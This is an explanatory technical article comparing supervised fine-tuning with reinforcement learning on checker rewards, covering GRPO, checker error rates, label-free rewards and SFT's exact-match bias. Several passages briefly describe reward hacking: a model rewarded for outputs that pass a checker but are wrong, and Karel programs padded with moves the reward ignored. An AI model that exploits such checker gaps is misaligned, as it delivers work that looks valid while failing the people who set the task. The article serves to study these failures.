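# Training language models on a validity check or on reference examples

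## Two ways to train a model on a task that a program can check

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further for particular kinds of work, a phase called post-training. A computer can test the results of some of this work. For example, a compiler accepts or rejects a program, a test runner reports which tests the program passes, and a proof verifier accepts or rejects a proof. A *checker* is any program that takes a task and an output and returns a verdict or a score.

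When a checker exists, developers can choose between two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect finished examples, written by people or by a stronger model, and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning on the checker's results, they collect only the tasks. The model produces its own outputs, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. Both methods adjust the same network weights and are closely related mathematically. They differ in who writes the training text and how much each text influences training.

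### A sentence and its Lean statement

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so exactly that a compiler can check them. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is *autoformalization*, and it makes a convenient running example. Take the sentence "the sum of two even integers is even". One Lean translation is:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
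    Even (a + b) := sorry
```

The first line introduces two integers and assumes that each is even, and the second line states the conclusion. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts a statement that ends this way if the statement is well formed, so the task is only to translate the statement, not to prove it.

Training a model on this task by SFT requires pairs of an English sentence and a Lean statement that someone vouches for. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, trained models both ways on this problem. For SFT they used Lean Workbook, a collection of 25,200 such pairs, mostly from elementary mathematics. They compared their models with an existing translator that had been trained on 243,000 pairs.

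Reinforcement learning used 859 English sentences without their reference translations, although these existed. A two-stage check replaced them. The Lean compiler first tests whether the output is legal Lean, and a second language model then judges whether it means the same as the English. An output that passes both stages earns a reward of 1, and any other output earns 0. This reward is *label-free* because it depends only on the sentence and the output, not on a reference answer.

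An output is *valid* if the checker accepts it and *correct* if it is what the person who set the task wanted. A valid output can be incorrect, and when a model is rewarded for such outputs, researchers call it reward hacking.

### What a model's probabilities are

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write an output, the computer draws a token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is therefore a product, as Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, write it for programs:

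$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training changes. The product shrinks quickly as the number of tokens grows. If a Lean statement has 20 tokens and the model gives each one probability 0.9, the whole statement has probability of about 0.12.

### Imitating the reference

SFT takes a reference output $y^*$ for each prompt and raises its probability. Since sums are easier to handle than products, the quantity to minimise is the negative logarithm:

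$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1})$$

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the conventional way to train a model that writes programs. In the 20-token example, the loss starts at 2.1. If training raises the probability of each token from 0.9 to 0.95, the loss falls to 1.0 and the probability of the whole statement rises to 0.36. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives the reference a probability of 1.

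Two features of the formula matter later. First, every term is for a token of the reference, so other outputs the model might have written are affected only by losing probability as the reference gains it. Second, the model predicts each token from the reference's earlier tokens rather than its own, and it generates no text during training.

### Rewarding what passes

Reinforcement learning starts from a different quantity. Let $r(x, y)$ be the checker's reward for output $y$ on prompt $x$, and let $D$ be the collection of prompts. The objective, this time to maximise, is the average reward over outputs that the model itself writes:

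$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y)\, \right]$$

With a reward of 1 or 0, $J$ is simply the probability that a freshly written output passes the check.

The difficulty is that training works by small changes of $\theta$ in the direction that improves the objective, and a compiler offers no such direction. It returns a verdict, and one cannot differentiate a verdict. The way round this is the *policy gradient*. (The policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, is the model.) For a single prompt, $J$ is a sum over all possible outputs, $\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$. The reward of a given output does not depend on $\theta$; only the output's probability does. Since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, the gradient is

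$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \right]$$

One can estimate this from samples by having the model write some outputs, running the checker on each, and raising the log-probability of each output in proportion to its reward. The checker can be any program, because the method uses only the reward it returns.

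SFT also uses the term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$. With rewards of 1 and 0, a policy-gradient step amounts to an SFT step on the model's own accepted outputs instead of the reference. This difference has large effects because the training text now comes from the current model. Such training is called *on-policy*.

The raw estimate is noisy, and Le and colleagues warn that it can make training unstable. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, so that each output is weighted by how far its reward is above or below the baseline. Subtracting a constant leaves the gradient unchanged on average, because the probabilities of all outputs always sum to 1 and the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ over the model's own outputs is therefore zero. A good baseline is close to the expected reward on that prompt.

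### One step of GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models, gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict reward. That network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO): sample several outputs for the same prompt and use their average reward as the baseline. (The rewards in that work still came from a learned scoring model. The algorithm is indifferent to their source.)

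Suppose the model writes four translations of the sentence about even integers, and the two-stage check of Huang and colleagues scores them.

| Output | Verdict | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement given earlier | passes both stages | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| The same, with `EvenNumber` for `Even`, a name Lean's library lacks | compiler rejects it | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
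| The same, without the assumptions that $a$ and $b$ are even | compiles, but the meaning differs | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| The English sentence pasted in after the theorem's name | compiler rejects it | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each output's *advantage* is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

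where $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update then raises the log-probability of every token in the first output with weight 1.73 and lowers that of every token in the other three with weight 0.58. This is blunt. In the second output a single name is wrong, and yet the whole text takes the penalty. What saves the procedure is that the four advantages sum to zero. Where all four outputs begin with the same tokens, the upward and downward pushes on those tokens cancel (exactly if the outputs are equally long, roughly otherwise), and the net change falls on the places where the accepted output and the rejected ones part.

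Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. A single success among four outputs gets an advantage of 1.73, and a single success among sixteen gets 3.87. If all the outputs fail or all pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

One complication remains. Generating text is slow, so developers often write a large batch of outputs and make several updates from it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the model wrote 8,192 outputs at a time, 16 to a question, which the developers split into 16 portions with one update on each. By the last portion the model has already moved away from the version that wrote the text. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ between a token's probability under the current model and its probability under the model that wrote it, and it maximises

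$$\min\Big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\Big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

averaged first over the tokens $t$ of each output $i$, then over the outputs in the group, and then over prompts. The clipping sets a limit on how much a single batch can change. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in an accepted output stops gaining once its probability has risen by a fifth, and a token in a rejected output stops losing once its probability has fallen by a fifth.

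The last term, the *KL penalty*, is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning began. The penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour for a small gain in reward.

Practice has moved away from the penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and Huang and colleagues dropped the term. Two set-ups from autumn 2026, in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* and *Beyond the Verdict*, also omit it. The first divides by the standard deviation, while the second only subtracts the mean, which would give advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 in the worked example. Because "GRPO" in a recent paper can refer to any of several close variants, it is worth checking which one the paper uses.

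### Where the method came from

Rewards from running code predate the current generation of models. Seq2SQL, a 2017 system that turns questions into database queries, learned from the result of executing each query, according to the survey *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023). *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (2022) used a reward of 1 for a program that compiles and −1 for one that does not. A few months later, Le and colleagues added unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Their reward was −1 for code that fails to compile, −0.6 for code that crashes, −0.3 for code that fails a test and +1 for code that passes every test. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) combined similar feedback with PPO and a KL penalty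 in a system called PPOCoder. Its reward also scored structural similarity to a reference program, so it still needed labels.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), for the final training stage in *Tülu 3*. They took the standard set-up for learning from human preferences and replaced the network that predicts what people will like with a verification function. RLVR includes rewards that need labels as well as rewards that don't. About half of the 30,000 prompts in *Tülu 3* were mathematics problems, rewarded by comparing the model's answer with a known one, and the other half were instructions with constraints that a program could test directly.

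*DeepSeek-R1* then made the method famous. It describes R1-Zero, a version trained with no SFT stage and rewarded for correct final answers in mathematics and for passing test cases in programming. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The mathematics reward again relied on known answers, so this result is better evidence that a model can learn from verdicts instead of demonstrations than that it can learn without known answers.

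By late 2026, RLVR is routine. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) calls it the standard approach to post-training, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a laboratory's report on a current model, uses it without explanation, as something already familiar. That model is trained with SFT, then reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own outputs and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities on them. The developers left the algorithms unchanged and worked instead on producing checkable tasks and environments on a large scale, which they credit with essentially all of the improvement. Their pipeline generates each task with both a reference solution and a reward signal, so a large laboratory can use the two methods one after the other, but it still has to decide how much to rely on each.

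## What makes a reward label-free and what makes it verifiable

"Label-free" describes how much reference information a reward uses, which can be nothing beyond the prompt, a few expected results, a final answer, or a whole reference output. "Verifiable" describes how reliably the reward tracks correctness. A reward can have either property without the other. For example, comparing a model's answer with an answer key is hard to fool but needs a label, while rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often needs no label but doesn't check whether that answer is correct.

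Published usage blurs the terms "label-free" and "verifiable". In *CPMöbius*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model on problems that a second model invents. They treat the model's most common answer as the right one and call agreement with it a "verifiable reward". *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) calls such majority answers pseudo-labels, which is a better name because a majority answer replaces a label but not a check.

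### Soundness and completeness

A checker is *sound* if no incorrect output passes it, and *complete* if no correct output fails it. Both properties depend on the task. If the task is to write legal Python, a Python parser has both. If the task is to write a program that sorts a list, the same parser is still complete, because every working program parses, but unsound, because an empty file parses too.

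Real checkers are imperfect to varying degrees. The *false-positive rate* is the share of incorrect outputs that pass, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of correct outputs that fail. Many studies instead report *precision* (the share of passing outputs that are correct) and *recall* (the share of correct outputs that pass). Recall is one minus the false-negative rate. Precision depends on the model as well as the checker. For example, a checker that passes every correct output and a tenth of the incorrect ones has a precision of 91% for a model that is right half the time, but 53% for a model that is right one time in ten.

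Measuring any of these rates requires a better judge of correctness than the checker being tested, and often no perfect judge exists. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses a stricter checker, which it treats as a proxy for correctness rather than proof.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, show how the two error rates combine in training. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, and let $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ be the false-positive and false-negative rates. The average reward is then

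$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $\rho^+$, the false positive rate. Checker errors then scale the difference between a correct and an incorrect output by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, where $\rho^-$ is the false negative rate. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one study in the survey measured no false positives and 10.4% false negatives for a rule-based answer checker, so $J$ is 0.90. A language model acting as judge had 33.6% and 16.2%, so its $J$ is 0.50. The formula assumes that errors fall at random among the correct outputs and among the incorrect ones. If a particular kind of incorrect output reliably passes, a model can learn to produce it, and false positives then do much more harm than $J$ suggests.

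### From a parser to a reference solution

The common checks for formal output can be put in order by the reference information they use.

| Check | Reference information | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | none | the text is grammatical | everything about its behaviour |
| Compiling | none | names exist and types fit | whether it does the task |
| Static analysis | none | no known suspicious pattern | whether it does the task |
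| Proof checking | a formal statement | the statement is a theorem | whether the statement says what its author meant |
| Tests | expected results on chosen inputs | the program is right on those inputs | all other inputs |
| Comparison with a final answer | the answer | the two answers agree | whether the reasoning holds |
| Similarity | a whole reference output | the two texts look alike | whether the output works |

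*Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines several of these rewards exactly for Python. Its syntax reward is 1 if a parser can turn the program into a syntax tree. Its static-checking reward uses Pylint, which checks a program, without running it, for undefined names, unreachable code, unused variables and poor style. The reward is Pylint's score out of ten, divided by ten. This gives finer feedback than a yes or no, but it is somewhat less complete, since a working program with unconventional variable names loses points. A clean report is also little evidence that the program does the task, just as the Lean statement compiled even though it dropped the evenness assumptions.

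In proof checking, the weak point is the formal statement, which may not encode the intended problem. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step, accepts a proof only if it establishes the given statement, and it is about as reliable at this as software gets. But if the statement's assumptions contradict each other, for instance, anything follows from them and the proof is worthless. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings range from vacuous statements, which inflate scores, to unprovable ones, which lower them.

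Tests err mostly by accepting incorrect code. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, 15.3% of one model's samples passed the original tests but failed extended ones. On inspection, only about half of those samples were wrong, so the extended tests also rejected correct code. Test quality also depends on who writes the tests. In one study of software repair, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference fix.

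Comparison with a final answer has the opposite fault, because it rejects some correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined three widely used rule-based checkers for mathematics. Precision was above 99%, but average recall was 86% because the rules fail to match equivalent forms such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Recall fell to 78% on the hardest of the four datasets, and it was lower for stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match.

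A similarity reward uses the most reference information but gives the least reliable verdict. The version in *Beyond Execution* compares the generated program with the reference by short runs of tokens and the shapes of their syntax trees. It gives a high score to a copy of the reference with one wrong operator and a low score to a correct program that uses a different algorithm, so it is neither sound nor complete. A reward's reliability therefore depends on which property the check compares, not on how much reference information it uses.

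### Rewards without an outside check

Several rewards need no label because they rely on a model's judgment. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward *intrinsic* if it comes from the model being trained and *external* if it comes from something else, such as a compiler or a proof assistant.

Majority voting is the best-known intrinsic reward. The model answers a problem several times, and every sample that gives the most common answer gets a reward of 1. If seven of eight samples agree, GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of 0.38 and the eighth −2.65. If the eighth is right, training pushes hard against the correct answer. He and colleagues prove that, as long as the leading answer stays the same and each update raises its probability, that probability converges to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. In their experiments with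 a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training on the voting reward at first matched training on true answers, but then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. The most stable settings they found only delayed this to around 1,000 steps. Intrinsic rewards did hold up on small datasets, where they can still be useful.

Voting also requires counting how many samples give the same answer. Two samples can both contain the answer "12", but two correct programs rarely have the same text, so voting does not carry over directly to code or proofs.

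A reward based on the model's own confidence, computed from the probabilities it gave to the tokens it wrote, has no such restriction. But a model can easily become more confident without being right more often, and how this happens depends on the formula. He and colleagues found that rewarding the probability of the whole output produced very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding average certainty per token produced repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.

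Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, take the probabilities from a different model instead. An output gets more reward when a frozen "verifier" model from another family assigns it a higher probability. They trained small models to follow open-ended instructions, and two language-model judges preferred the trained versions to the originals in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons. For one model, a verifier with random weights still produced a win rate of 55.8%, compared with 70.0% for the best real verifier, so the gain depends partly, but not entirely, on what the verifier learned in training. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the reward measures how predictable a response is, not whether it is correct.

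A language model acting as judge at least assesses correctness, but its verdict is an estimate, with error rates like those on MATH-500. *FormaRL* uses such a judge in the second stage of its check, so its reward is label-free but only partly mechanical.

### A vote that needs a proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines a pseudo-label and a check in one reward, so one can see what each contributes. The model answers a mathematics problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. A second model translates the problem and the candidate into a Lean statement, a third checks that the translation is faithful, and a fourth tries up to 16 times to prove the statement. If Lean accepts a proof, the answers that match the candidate earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

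If no proof appears, the candidate may be wrong, or the translation or proof search may have failed. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from equal rewards, so JURY-RL uses a fallback named ResZero instead of giving every sample zero. ResZero slightly penalises the candidate and distributes reward among the remaining answers according to their popularity. In Chen and colleagues' worked example, four samples give the unproved candidate, three give answer $b$ and one gives answer $c$. Each sample with the candidate gets −0.025, each with $b$ gets 0.108, and the one with $c$ gets −0.225, so the rewards sum to zero. Answer $b$ has not been checked either, because the fallback is another vote, this time among the remaining answers. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the fallback supplied the reward for 47% of cases at the start and 29% after 400 steps.

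Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks of mathematics, code and general ability.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Known answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Language model as judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
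| Proof, otherwise zero | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof, otherwise majority vote | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| JURY-RL (proof, otherwise ResZero) | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

JURY-RL matched training on known answers and beat voting and judging on all three models. Using the proof with no fallback beat plain voting on two of the three.

JURY-RL's lead over majority voting is at most 2.8 points, and there is reason to be cautious about a margin this small. Chen and colleagues blame the poor result of "proof, otherwise majority vote" on rewarding a majority answer that had failed verification. By their own formula, however, that reward is identical to plain majority voting, because the most common answer earns 1 whether or not the proof succeeds. Yet the scores for the two differ by 4.4 and 7.3 points on the two Qwen models. Either the runs differed in something besides the reward, or voting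 gives very different results from run to run.

Measurements of the check itself are more informative. The Lean pipeline had 84.5% precision and 88.0% recall, compared with 75.9% and 96.1% for a judge with 72 billion parameters. About 15 in 100 accepted answers were wrong, even though Lean had verified a proof for each, because of errors in the translation into Lean. Increasing the number of proof attempts from one to sixteen raised recall from about 30% to nearly 90%, but precision stayed near 85% because more attempts cannot correct a mistranslated statement. The check initially added about 200 seconds to a 100-second training step, compared with 80 for the judge, but reusing stored results reduced the delay when problems recurred.

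### Where the reference information hides

Ouyang and colleagues list the unit-test reward as needing no ground-truth solution, whereas Gupta and Joshi count a test suite as a reference, alongside the answer key. Both descriptions are defensible. Computing the reward requires only the program and its tests, but the expected results in those tests often come from running a reference solution. That solution then serves as a label for behaviour rather than text, so any program that behaves the same way passes, and any bug that the tests happen to record becomes part of the standard. The reference need not come from a person. Absolute Zero, a system described by He and colleagues, creates its own coding problems and gets the reference results by executing code.

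*Formal statements and specifications.* A theorem statement written by a mathematician specifies what to prove but not how, so a reward for proving it is label-free with respect to proofs. The same statement would be an ordinary reference output if the task were autoformalization, so whether something is a label depends on what the model has to produce. Machines can also write the statements. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, trained on millions of automatically formalized problems. A mistranslation matters less for AlphaProof than for JURY-RL, because a proof of a mistranslated statement is still a valid proof of that statement, whereas JURY-RL uses the proof to certify an answer to the original question in words.

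When a model translates a program into another language, one can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. This reward is label-free because the source program is part of the prompt. Yet the source specifies the desired behaviour far more completely than an English description would, including behaviour its owner may not want, such as bugs. He et al. mention a related reward in a system named DuPO, where the model must reconstruct the original input from its own output. That reward needs a further check, since a model that copied the input unchanged could reconstruct it perfectly.

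*Optimisation.* Some tasks have a score but no known best answer. For example, a program can easily check that a delivery route visits every city once and add up its length, but finding the shortest route may be infeasible. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, trained models on 12 such tasks from AtCoder, a programming-contest site. Their method, RiVER, samples 16 programs per task and runs them on the same 10 hidden test cases. In each case, an invalid result earns −1, the best valid result earns 1, and the other valid results earn between 0.5 and −0.5 according to rank. RiVER uses ranks because raw scores are on different scales, and a test case with scores in the thousands would outweigh one with scores in the tens.

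RiVER raised Qwen3-8B's rating on a benchmark of similar contests from 845 to 987. It also improved the model's results on three benchmarks of ordinary pass-or-fail programming by 2.4 points on average. Training on the raw scores raised the contest rating to 903 but barely improved results on the other three benchmarks.

Soundness and completeness apply here only to the feasibility test. Beyond feasibility, a reward of 1 means only that the result was the best of these sixteen, and it may still be poor. Like a majority vote, the reward depends on the other samples in the group, so strictly it is not a function of the prompt and the output alone. Unlike a vote, it compares scores produced by an outside program.

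RiVER uses no reference program or known optimum, but the contest supplied a description, an official evaluator and a test-case generator for each task. "Label-free" usually means that training needs no reference outputs, though people still have to specify the task. How much work this saves depends on how widely one specification can be reused. A reference output applies to a single prompt. A test suite or evaluator also applies to a single task, but it can grade any number of different attempts. A compiler applies to every task in its language, and because it is so general, it contains no information about what a particular task requires.

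## The argument from many valid answers

Unlike a compiler, a reference output is specific to its task. It also fixes choices that the task leaves open, such as variable names or the order of steps. For instance, the Lean statement about even integers could name its assumptions differently or conclude that 2 divides $a + b$, but SFT trains the model towards one version.

Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*. They studied programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Their model had to infer a program from five pairs of grids, each showing the world before and after the program ran. In their example, one program repeats "put down a marker, move, turn left" four times, and another repeats the same actions as long as the robot's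 square has no marker. Both produce the required grid, but if the training data contains the fixed-count version, SFT penalises the other. Bunel and colleagues call this problem *program aliasing*.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most formal tasks have many valid outputs.
2. SFT rewards only the output that happens to be in the data.
3. Any valid output would serve the person who set the task.
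4. So SFT spends effort on a distinction that does not matter, and a reward for validity avoids this.

The claim that any valid output would serve is the easiest to dispute. The two Karel programs produce the same result on the grid in the illustration, but they can produce different results on a grid that already has markers, and the user may have wanted one program in particular. The reference then carries information that the check lacks. Users may also care about running time or a human style of writing, which a check of results doesn't measure. SFT's extra effort is therefore wasted only to the extent that the checker covers what the user wants.

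### Four outputs and two updates

A small example shows what the effort involves. Suppose a model can give only four outputs to a prompt. It computes a score, called a *logit*, for each output, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Outputs A, B and C are valid, D is invalid, and the reference is C. The last two columns show which way each method moves the logits.

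| Output | Valid | Probability | SFT step | Expected-reward step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.05 |
| B | yes | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.03 |
| C (the reference) | yes | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.01 |
| D | no | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.09 |

The SFT step is $1 - p$ for the reference and $-p$ for every other output. The expected-reward step is $p_i(r_i - J)$, where $J$ is the probability of a valid output, here 0.9. SFT pushes down each alternative to the reference in proportion to its probability, regardless of validity. The most probable valid alternative is therefore pushed down the most, and in this example SFT pushes the valid output A down five times as hard as the invalid output D.

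Adding the SFT step to the logits and recomputing the probabilities gives 0.35 for A, 0.26 for B, 0.29 for C and 0.105 for D. The chance of a valid output falls from 0.900 to 0.895. Lowering A and B frees much of their probability, and some of it goes to D, whose logit SFT barely changes. The expected-reward step raises the chance of a valid output to 0.911.

The damage here is temporary. A second SFT step raises the chance of a valid output to 0.916, and training to the end would put all the probability on C, which is valid. The lasting damage is on new prompts, for which the model has no reference to memorise. It can only guess which of the valid answers an author would have chosen, and the prompt may contain no clue.

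One can measure the wasted effort exactly, because the SFT loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(C) = -\log P(\text{valid}) \;-\; \log P(C \mid \text{valid})$$

Of the total loss of 2.30, 0.11 concerns validity and 2.20 concerns the choice of C over A and B. About 95% of the loss therefore comes from a distinction that doesn't affect the checker's result.

Real models compute logits for single tokens, and *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same arithmetic applies at each token. If A and C begin with the same words, SFT raises the probability of those words, and A loses probability only from the point where they diverge. An answer that differs from the reference in one variable name therefore loses much less probability than one that uses a different method.

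The fault in SFT comes from using a single reference, not from maximising a log-probability where reinforcement learning maximises a plain probability. Dropping the second part of the loss leaves $-\log P(\text{valid})$, which still has a logarithm but treats all valid outputs alike. Its step is the expected-reward step divided by 0.9, so no valid output's logit goes down. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training method on this objective. It proves that the gradient equals the average SFT gradient over the model's own successful outputs, which one can estimate by dividing by the number of successes in a group instead of the group's size. The logarithm also helps, because it gives a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time 100 times the weight that plain expected reward gives it. In experiments, the method matched or beat GRPO in every setting.

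Expected reward is also biased, towards answers that are already likely. It raises A's logit more than C's only because A was already more likely, and after one step C's probability has fallen from 0.100 to 0.098 although C is valid. Over many steps, the model can come to produce only a few answers.

### What happened in Karel

Bunel and colleagues' experiment shows both effects. They generated a million random Karel programs as references and trained a model on them with SFT. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 to any program that handled the five given examples and a sixth that the model had not seen. In most versions, they computed the update from the model's most probable programs, found with a search procedure, instead of from random samples.

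| Training | Top program passes all six examples (%) | Top program is identical to the reference (%) | One of the top 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.91 | 39.94 | 86.37 |
| Then reward, random samples | 68.39 | 34.74 | not reported |
| Then reward, most probable programs | 75.72 | 8.21 | 83.49 |
| The same, with a term for diversity | 76.20 | 31.25 | 85.86 |
| The same, with diversity and a bonus for fast programs | 77.12 | 32.17 | 85.38 |

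In the third row, the share of passing programs rises by four points while the share identical to the reference falls by 32, so matching the reference and solving the task are clearly different goals. Some of that fall, however, occurred because the model's top predictions had become variants of one program with useless moves added, such as a left turn followed by a right turn. These moves did not affect the reward. Adding a diversity term restored most of the exact matches, and the pass rate still improved slightly.

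Other results in the table don't fit a simple reading. After SFT alone, 44% of the passing programs already differed from the reference, so SFT had not eliminated the alternatives. SFT also stayed ahead when the model could submit 50 programs. Reinforcement learning on random samples did worse than SFT, and Bunel and colleagues could not get good results from reinforcement learning without running SFT first.

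The gain was largest where references were scarce. With 10,000 programs instead of a million, SFT reached 12.58%, while training with reward on the most probable programs reached 25.28%. Using random samples instead gave zero. Reward on the most probable programs also raised exact matches from 8.93% to 17.63%, although it gave no extra credit for matching the reference.

### SFT as a reward for exact match

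Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, put the argument into the language of reinforcement learning. They rewrite the SFT gradient as an average over outputs that the model itself samples:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

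The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the sample is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. The identity holds because only the reference contributes to the average, and its probability cancels. The fraction takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient, so SFT behaves like reinforcement learning with an implicit reward that requires an exact match and grows as the match becomes less likely. In the four-output example, C gets a reward of 10, while the valid outputs A and B get 0, the same as D. If C had a probability of 0.001, its reward would be 1,000.

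SFT's gradient on the reference's logit is $1 - p$, which cannot exceed 1. The inverse probability keeps this gradient near 1 for references that are very unlikely under the model, whereas expected reward moves rare outputs very little. SFT also never samples these references, so it does not have the variance of a sampled estimate. Wu and colleagues' claim that the inverse probability causes very large gradients and poor generalisation therefore needs some care, as does the similar description in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) of a variance that grows without bound.

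Their correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss by the reference's probability, treated as a constant, which cancels the inverse probability. In the example, this shrinks all four numbers in the SFT step tenfold, to −0.05, −0.03, +0.09 and −0.01, so A is still pushed down five times as hard as D. DFT removes the inverse-probability weighting but still rewards only an exact match with the reference.

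It nevertheless works well in practice when each token's loss is multiplied by that token's probability. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 15.92% to 18.01% with SFT and to 31.58% with DFT. A 7-billion-parameter model in the same family went from 21.25% to 23.62% with SFT and to 37.15% with DFT. On HumanEval, SFT lowered one coding model's score from 62.2% to 54.9%, and DFT raised it to 67.7%. Weighting by the probability of the whole output, as the derivation literally recommends, left the smaller Qwen model at 15.75%, because such probabilities are so small that the loss almost vanishes.

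The derivation by itself does not explain the gain. The tokens to which the trained model gives the lowest probabilities offer a better clue. Wu and colleagues found that these are mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. The argument from many valid answers applies to single words too, because the same step of a proof can be phrased in many ways. Token-level weighting lets training ignore wording that the model would be unlikely to produce.

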